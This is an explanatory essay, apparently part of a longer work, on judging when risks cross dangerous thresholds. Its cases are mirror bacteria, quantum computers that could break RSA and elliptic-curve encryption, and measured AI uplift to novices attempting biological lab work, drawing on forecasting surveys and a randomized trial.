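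In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied it. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or clear a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could then spread like an invasive species with few predators. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

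The mirror-life scenario resembles grey goo but needs fewer doubtful assumptions. Ordinary bacteria already copy themselves and live off their surroundings, and a mirror version could do the same if it found suitable food. Adamala and colleagues think it could, because some nutrients have no handedness.

The evidence for the danger is still indirect, because nobody can test the immune response to a whole mirror bacterium without making one. In experiments, mirror proteins have resisted being broken down into the fragments that the immune system examines, and they haven't reliably triggered antibodies. Pessimistic assumptions about mirror bacteria lead to a catastrophe, whereas pessimistic assumptions about a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere do not. The argument about mirror bacteria therefore depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

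Adamala and colleagues call widespread harm plausible but give no probability. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, is quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* as saying that they did not have enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be". Their case against building mirror bacteria rests partly on the benefits being small. Suppose the benefits were worth $10 billion and a disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output (both figures are invented). The expected loss would then exceed the benefits if the probability of disaster were above 1 in 10,000. Someone who expects much larger benefits, or who thinks the probability is one in a billion, would reach a different conclusion.

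### Why researchers gave up the goal

Some of the 38 authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. Some had spent years working towards it, according to *Mirror Life*, a Think Global Health article by two of them. The group included people who build synthetic cells, as well as specialists in immunology, ecology and plant disease who could judge what would happen if such a cell escaped. Most began as sceptics and became "deeply concerned" during the analysis.

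This is better evidence than a warning from people who were alarmed from the start, but it has a selection problem, since anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. The group includes the geneticist George Church, one of the few scientists to defend parts of He Jiankui's experiment, so its members were not all inclined to caution.

They considered whether better containment would solve the problem. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, but it might evolve to survive without it, and laboratories have accidents. Someone else could remove the safeguard once the hard work of building the organism was done. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients or crops, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The useful products, such as longer-lasting drugs, don't require a living mirror organism, because chemists can make mirror molecules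 in other ways.

The article therefore recommends that funders and governments not support or permit any attempt to create mirror bacteria. It also recommends stopping well before that point by preventing anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. It would place no new restrictions on research on individual mirror molecules or on most work on ordinary synthetic cells. The limits are meant to keep every laboratory several difficult and expensive steps from the threshold, and would be reviewed as the science advances.

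The article gives a lead time of "at least a decade", and Think Global Health gives 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates from 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove hard. "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?" says Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38. These are expert judgements, with no record of similar forecasts to check them against. The lower end matters most for deciding when to act, because rules that take ten years to agree would arrive just in time if the lead time is ten years.

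### Where research should stop

Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss the warning. Few of them defended building a mirror bacterium, so the main argument was about how close to one research should be allowed to get. Much of the disagreement was about the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs much more cheaply, but building it would also be a step toward a mirror cell. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

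Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism is still far out of reach and that broad limits would hold back valuable research on molecules. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared restrictions to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. The comparison is a good argument against stopping research on basic tools with many uses, but it is less convincing against a ban on the organism itself, which has few known uses.

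Zhu's objection is strongest against limits on components, because those limits sacrifice real benefits while the danger is still several steps away. Stopping earlier gives up more useful research but leaves more room for error in judging how hard the remaining steps are. To settle the disagreement, Zhu and the 38 authors would need to estimate both the probability of disaster and how much closer each component brings someone to a living cell. Szostak's "who knows?" about the second estimate is a reason for some extra margin.

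### Why only one warning came early

He Jiankui decided who heard about his experiment, and he told most of them in confidence. Each knew only part of the story and could not have warned anyone without accusing him. The scientists who warned about mirror life did not have to accuse anyone, because they drew their argument from published science. They could check it with one another for as long as they needed before going public.

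A scientist who spoke up in 2018 could have lost a friendship, a business relationship or a reputation for discretion, while the benefit would have gone to children the scientist would never meet. The scientists who warned about mirror life gave up a distant ambition, and their proposal allowed most of the neighbouring research to continue. They had less to lose by giving the warning, though that doesn't make it any less likely to be right. Zhu, who objects to the limits, does research that stricter limits could affect.

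He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic, and anyone who learned of his plan in January 2018 had at most three months to act. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost of creating mirror microbes at about half a billion dollars over 10 to 30 years. A project of that size would need major funders and specialist suppliers, who would have many chances to notice it and refuse to take part. The cost is a leading indicator because, if it falls to what a start-up can raise, a small group could attempt the work with as few outsiders watching as in Shenzhen.

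## Quantum computers that could break encryption

Researchers publish estimates of how large a quantum computer would need to be to break encryption, and anyone can compare them with existing machines. Since 2019, the estimates have shrunk by more than the machines have grown. By contrast, nobody knows how many hard steps separate today's biology from a mirror bacterium.

Much of the internet's security relies on RSA, a system in which the owner of a key multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. In RSA-2048, a common version, the product has 617 digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack by ordinary computers would take about 2¹¹² operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would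 need around 160 million years.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method of factoring numbers with a quantum computer. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, repeating every four steps. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Some starting numbers don't work as 2 does here, and then one tries another. For a 617-digit number, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can process all the powers together in a combined state, and Shor's algorithm allows the length of the cycle to be found by measuring the result.

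A version of Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses shorter keys and protects Bitcoin and much web traffic. Ciphers such as AES, which encrypt most of the data once two computers share a key, are much safer. The known quantum attack on AES-128 takes about 2⁶⁴ steps in sequence, which would last about 585,000 years at one step per microsecond. The dangerous threshold is therefore a machine large and reliable enough to run Shor's algorithm on the RSA or elliptic-curve keys in common use.

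### Physical and logical qubits

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are prone to frequent errors. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) assumes that one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. Breaking an RSA-2048 key takes about 6.5 billion of the most resource-intensive operations, plus many others, so a machine without error correction would fail almost immediately.

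Error correction spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks them for errors. Adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a critical level. Above that level, adding them makes it less reliable.

Gidney's design needs 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use and 430 for each idle one, which can be stored more densely. The calculation uses 131 active and 1,280 idle logical qubits, and the area that carries out the operations takes another 170,352 physical qubits:

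131 × 1,352 + 1,280 × 430 + 170,352 = 897,864.

He rounds this up to a million to leave some slack. Each run takes about 12 hours and has a 93 percent chance of finishing without a logical error. The attack needs about nine runs, or five days in all.

### A gap that closes from both sides

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that the task would take 20 million qubits. Gidney's lower 2025 estimate uses the same hardware assumptions, so the whole reduction comes from better methods. He cut the logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400, packed the idle ones more tightly and accepted a longer running time.

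The 2026 estimates for RSA are much lower because they assume different hardware. Gidney's qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their neighbours. Longer connections allow more efficient error correction, and the Pinnacle design, by Webster and colleagues, uses them to lower the estimate to 98,000 qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, base their estimate on atoms that lasers can move, which allows distant qubits to be brought together. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, base theirs on superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of quantum error, in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. Google's Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*,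 kept the flat grid but estimated the resources needed to break elliptic-curve keys.

Existing machines are far smaller. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected processing on up to 500 atoms. Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that IBM's Condor chip has 1,121 qubits. Physicists at Caltech have trapped 6,100 atoms but have not yet computed with them.

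| Estimate or machine | Key it would break | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Pinnacle design, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | 1 month |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
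| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | 62 minutes |
| Error-corrected atom processor | none | up to 500 | – |
| IBM Condor | none | 1,121 | – |
| Caltech atom array | none | 6,100 (not computing) | – |

In 2019 the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 was nearly 380,000 times the number in Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip. Gidney's estimate of a million is 2,000 times the number in the 500-atom processor. The requirement fell by a factor of 20 while the hardware grew by a factor of about nine, so theorists closed more of the gap than engineers did. The comparison is rough because it mixes different kinds of qubit and ignores their error rates. A new paper can lower this threshold even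 if the hardware doesn't improve, unlike the threshold for Fermi's pile, which stayed at k = 1.

The smallest designs also rely on the least tested hardware. Babbush and colleagues object that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that nobody has simulated its codes extensively. They think half a million qubits on a flat grid would probably be easier to build. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (September 2026), a paper on machine design, still assumes about a million qubits. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut his estimate tenfold without changing his hardware assumptions. The lower RSA estimates in the table all use different hardware assumptions, so they don't refute him.

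The most extreme assumption behind Alice & Bob's figure is that a qubit goes about 100 years between errors of the suppressed kind. The company has measured 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. But the figure is not very sensitive to this assumption. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that at about one hour between errors, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 23,000, so an assumption wrong by a factor of almost a million would only double the size of the machine. The company has an obvious interest in a low number, and the study has not been peer reviewed, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*.

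### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a suitable machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into a simple test. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years it will take to migrate to new encryption, and Z the years until the machine exists. If

X + Y > Z,

some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

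Suppose an organisation's messages must stay secret for 10 years (X), migrating to new encryption takes 7 years (Y), and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 12 years away (Z). X and Y add up to 17, which exceeds Z by 5, so the organisation is already five years late. The messages it sends this year are safe because their secrecy will no longer matter when the machine arrives. Those it sends after year 2 will still need protection then, and it will keep sending vulnerable messages until it finishes migrating in year 7. To avoid any exposure, it would have to finish in two years.

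Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, are less urgent. A forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery, so X is usually zero. With the same Y and Z, the organisation would have five years to spare.

Nobody knows Z, so an organisation has to estimate the probability that the machine will arrive within X + Y years.

### What experts expect

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, has published a yearly survey on this question since 2019. Mosca's company, evolutionQ, runs it. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, explain that experts choose a range of likelihood for each of several horizons, from 5 to 30 years. The organisers then average the answers in an "optimistic" way, using the upper ends of the ranges, and in a "pessimistic" way. (The optimists here are those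 who expect the machine soon.)

In the 2024 edition, the average chance of a quantum computer that could break encryption within ten years was 19 percent on the pessimistic reading and 34 percent on the optimistic one. The optimistic figure for five years was 14 percent. The latest edition, dated March 2026, puts the ten-year chance at 28 to 49 percent, the highest so far, according to Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*. Half of the respondents put the ten-year chance at about 50 percent or more. Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security* adds that the probability rises further over 15 years.

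Under Mosca's inequality, if an organisation's X and Y add up to ten years, the experts' estimates imply a 28 to 49 percent chance that it is already late. The chance is higher in the example above, where X and Y add up to 17 years.

The survey has several weaknesses. The sample is small and changes from year to year, with 32 experts in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* and 26 in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. Most people who know enough to answer work on quantum computing and may be too hopeful about their own field. EvolutionQ sells products that protect against quantum computers, a conflict of interest that the Global Risk Institute's 2024 report discloses. Nobody can check how well calibrated the experts are on an event that hasn't happened. Some increase is natural because each year's ten-year window ends a year later, but the optimistic figure rose by 15 points, which is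 too much for that alone to explain, so either the experts learned something or different experts replied. The 2025 report came out about three weeks before the estimates by Cain's and Babbush's teams, so respondents could not have taken them into account.

### What to measure

In 2019 a committee of the US National Academies said it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within a decade. The committee thought it was too early to predict a date. Instead, it proposed tracking progress by the number of physical qubits a machine can run at a constant average error rate in the near term, and by the number of logical qubits later.

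Holding the error rate constant is sensible because a company can easily announce a bigger chip whose extra qubits are too noisy to use. But both measures track only the hardware, so someone relying on them alone would have missed the 20-fold fall in the requirement between 2019 and 2025.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose breaking an outdated 512-bit finite-field Diffie–Hellman key as an intermediate test. Ordinary computers can already break such keys, so a success would create no new danger. The calculation uses all the components of an attack on RSA-2048 but needs only 6,656 qubits on their design. A machine that passed would have to grow to 3.4 times its size to threaten RSA-2048. If, for illustration, machines doubled in size every year, the test would give less than two years of warning, or even less if the methods improved meanwhile. That is enough time to confirm that the threat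 is real, but too little for a seven-year migration.

### Deadlines for an uncertain date

Since no indicator is sure to give enough warning, governments have set deadlines without waiting for one. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which ordinary computers can run but quantum computers should not be able to break. NIST's draft plan would discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. A 2022 White House memorandum also set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035.

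On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that moved up the migration deadlines for the most important systems. Federal agencies must protect the exchange of encryption keys on these systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. Protecting key exchange first fits Mosca's inequality, because recorded messages are already at risk and most signatures are not. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that the White House budget office then gave agencies 120 days to write their plans and kept 2035 as the date for full migration. National security systems are exempt from the order, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*. The European Union's roadmap also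 gives critical infrastructure until 2030.

Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 is "too late. Way too late", because adversaries are collecting data now. She has a point, since a message sent in late 2030 may need to stay secret until 2040, and no deadline can protect messages that someone has already recorded.

Switching to post-quantum encryption too quickly is also risky. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that in 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer. For the transition, Pappalardo and colleagues recommend hybrid schemes, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

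Under the cost-and-loss rule, early migration is justified even if the machine will probably not be built soon. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the government's priority systems, apart from national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. At the survey's lower probability of 28 percent, the migration is worth its cost if it would prevent a loss of more than about $25 billion. Even if the machine is never built, agencies will have replaced much old and poorly documented software.

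### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics think that large quantum computers will never work. The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that noise will always be too high for error correction to succeed at scale. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov doubts that anyone can control so many delicate quantities at once. In 2024, however, Google's researchers reported that their logical qubit became more reliable as they added physical qubits, as theory predicts when the error rate is below a critical level. Cain and colleagues say that atom-based machines have also operated at half that level. These results are strong evidence against the claim that error correction can't work, but the machines had at most a few hundred qubits, and new kinds of noise could still appear in larger ones.

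Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary*, reply that there is "no known fundamental barrier" to building such a computer and that the question is more "when" than "if". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because in 2006 the National Research Council saw no fundamental barrier to shaping matter atom by atom, and nobody has built a molecular assembler since. The case for quantum computing is stronger because researchers have measured the error rates that matter and reduced them.

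Other sceptics point to the lack of results. More than thirty years after Shor's discovery, quantum computers have factored only tiny numbers, and many of the claimed records used shortcuts that depend on knowing the answer. In 2025 the cryptographers Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked these records by matching them with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. Their criticism is fair, but factoring records are a poor leading indicator. A machine without error correction can perform thousands of operations, and an attack on RSA-2048 needs billions, so the largest number factored may stay tiny until error correction works well and then grow very quickly.

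A third complaint is that many of the people who publish low estimates have something to sell. Google and Alice & Bob build quantum computers, and most of Cain's colleagues work for Oratomic, which is developing the atom-based kind. This is a good reason to distrust the dates companies announce. It matters less for the decision to migrate, which can be justified even if the machine isn't close. Gidney, who works for Google, doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030. He supports the deadlines anyway because, he says, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

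### Could someone cross the threshold in secret?

A government that could read other countries' messages would have good reason to keep that secret. Britain hid its wartime success against the German Enigma cipher until the 1970s. Decrypting recorded messages also leaves no trace on the victim's computers, so the victim might never find out.

A secret programme can use all the public research as well as its own, so the published estimates are an upper limit on what it needs, provided their hardware assumptions hold. It would still have to build the hardware. A machine with a million qubits would need a large industrial effort, and outsiders might notice the purchases or that scientists had stopped publishing. It would probably be easier to hide a machine with 20,000 qubits. As the estimates fall, the threshold gets closer and it becomes harder to see someone cross it.

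Bitcoin could provide one unintended warning that someone has a quantum computer able to break encryption. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that leaves the public key exposed, and many of the owners have lost access to them. If large numbers of these coins began to move after years of inactivity, everyone could see it. A thief would probably set off this warning, but an intelligence agency would not, because it would leave the coins alone.

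When researchers stop publishing on a subject, that can also be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Google's researchers have now begun to withhold some of their own work. Babbush and colleagues published the size of their attack on elliptic curves but kept the detailed instructions secret to avoid helping attackers.

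Szilard had faced the same problem in 1939, when the results he wanted to hide were his best evidence. Babbush's team solved it with a zero-knowledge proof, a technique unavailable to Szilard. They wrote a program that tests their secret method for the main step of the attack on 9,000 random inputs, then published a cryptographic proof that the method had passed. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the method. It supports their count of logical qubits and operations, but not their estimate of the physical machine needed.

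Others soon reached similar results despite the secrecy. The faster version of Google's attack needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million of the most resource-intensive operations. In October 2026, about seven months later, Pappalardo and colleagues openly described an attack that needs 1,462 logical qubits and about 58 million such operations.

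## AI help with biological weapons

Forecasters underestimated how well AI could answer questions about biology and overestimated how much the answers would help beginners in the laboratory. Around the start of 2025, most experts in one survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Later that year, another panel predicted that AI would more than double the share of beginners who could complete a set of real laboratory tasks, but in the trial, beginners with AI did no better than those without it.

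AI help with biological weapons comes in degrees, and its value depends on who is asking. Advice that saves a trained virologist a few hours may be useless to someone with no laboratory experience. This makes the threshold for dangerous help hard to define and even harder to test. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on chatbots and biological design tools, described the existing studies as at an early stage and often speculative or limited in method.

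### Five times the risk if AI passed a test

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The researchers then described thirteen things AI might become able to do and asked how each would change the answer. The experts' median rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

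The test asks about practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a format in which each question lists four to ten statements and the person has to pick out all the true ones. A random guess is right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten, so even a low score can reflect real knowledge. Virologists with internet access and 15 to 30 minutes per question averaged 22 percent.

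The higher risk estimate, 1.5 percent, was conditional on AI reaching the virologists' level by early 2026. Someone who gave both that estimate and the lower one, 0.3 percent, can't have thought AI had more than a 20 percent chance of reaching that level by then, because 0.2 × 1.5 percent already accounts for the whole 0.3 percent. This is only a rough guide to the group's view, since the two medians may come from different people. Williams and her colleagues then had o3 compared with the virologists and found that it had already reached their level.

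By their own figures, the experts should now put the risk five times as high. But when the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, questioned a second panel later in 2025, the median forecast for nearly the same event was still 0.3 percent. The second panel also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised its forecast. The panels had different members, so individual experts may not have contradicted themselves. People may also take a test less seriously once a machine has passed it. Whatever the reason, the estimate did not rise after the condition was met, and a conditional forecast works as a warning only if someone acts on it at that point.

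### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much LLMs help novices in biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

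Three of the tasks stood in for the core steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless and could not reproduce on its own. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. These are the success rates, as given in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial:

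| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The main outcome, in the last row, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The best estimate is that AI multiplied the success rate by 0.79, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

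The interval is wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but it is evidence against a very large effect. One or two unusually capable people could also have changed the comparison.

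In an unplanned analysis that combined the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95 percent range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86 percent probability that it helps at all. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these aren't 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches the sixth step has also passed the fifth. The clearest benefit was in growing cells. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without it (p = 0.025).

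### What the forecasters had expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the second panel, which had 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results came out, the median member expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The median superforecaster expected 8 and 16 percent, and the median virologist 30 and 40 percent. The biosecurity experts' medians were in between.

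The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The virologists' main error was thinking beginners were far more capable than they were, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started. They do not seem to have overrated AI, since their forecasts implied that it would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to the later estimate from the combined data. The superforecasters' forecasts implied a doubling.

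After three months, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

These changes are small compared with the disagreement within the panel. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people tend to move towards a group's view whether or not it is right.

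The panel's median risk estimate would rise to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and to 1.3 percent if half of the participants succeeded. The panel did not expect either result soon. Its median forecast was that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

### Why a high score may not help a beginner

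Zhang and colleagues also studied beginners, but on a computer. They gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners averaged 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, above the virologists' 22 percent. That comparison somewhat favors the beginners, because the virologists had a tight time limit.

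The beginners had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the people in Active Site's laboratory used much the same models that summer. The tasks or the way people used the models, rather than better AI, must therefore explain why one study found a large effect and the other didn't.

One reason is that experts write the test questions. Describing a problem in the right technical terms is part of solving it, and a beginner with a dish of dying cells may not know what to ask. Beginners are also worse at noticing a wrong answer. On most of the tests for which Zhang and colleagues had the comparison, the best models scored higher alone than beginners did with their help, so beginners were not getting all the help the models could provide. On the one test where AI made no difference, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's value was in finding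 the right source.

Laboratory work also differs from a test because one bad step can ruin weeks of work, while a test gives marks for each correct answer. Some of the skill is in watching and handling things, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of what they were looking at. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

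Many readers took the trial as proof that hands-on skill, often called tacit knowledge, keeps beginners from making a virus. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026, after researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had gone through the participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, a problem a computer can solve, and then assemble them. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them finished, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

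The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan on their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29. The 29 may have been more capable at everything, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. Still, bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem, and developers can fix that.

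Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. If so, the trial's result is already out of date in one important respect. But as of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial in which new beginners try to follow the better advice from that year's models. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience for protection.

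Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI still helps less with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this among working researchers. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. The test was run by a start-up and had only 20 tasks. Choosing an original experiment is also harder than following a known procedure, so the result is better evidence of how well AI can work as a scientist than of how well it can teach a beginner.

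### What each kind of evidence can do

Luca Righetti, who worked on both the first survey and the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, that a test could help to rule out danger while models scored below experts, because a model that couldn't answer the questions was unlikely to teach anyone else. Once models beat the experts, a company couldn't conclude from a high score either that its model was safe or that it was dangerous.

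A trial comes much closer to answering the question that matters, but it is slow. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another well-known biology benchmark.

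Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check how the quicker tests should be interpreted. This would work only for models that the developer can still restrict after release. If the developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), others can keep using an unrestricted copy whatever the next trial shows.

He also warns that a trial may underestimate the danger, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI and outsiders may later build better tools on top of a model. Active Site's trial included only beginners. People with some training could ask better questions and catch more mistakes, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may gain more than novices do. Measuring that gain would require recruiting experts and deciding what counts as success in work that nobody has done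 before.

### Declaring a threshold that nobody could rule out

AI companies had to make decisions before the trial was finished. Some had published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter precautions called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters against requests for help with weapons and better protection against theft of the model. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold, but did not say that it had. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor in the decision was Anthropic's own trials, in which AI noticeably improved novices' work on acquiring a biological weapon. They add that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people.

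In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies were arguably prudent. Waiting for the trial would have meant waiting until February 2026, and its result would not have settled the question. Filters also take months to build and improve, so a company that starts only when the evidence is clear will be late. Righetti makes this argument, even though his trial found less uplift than most people expected.

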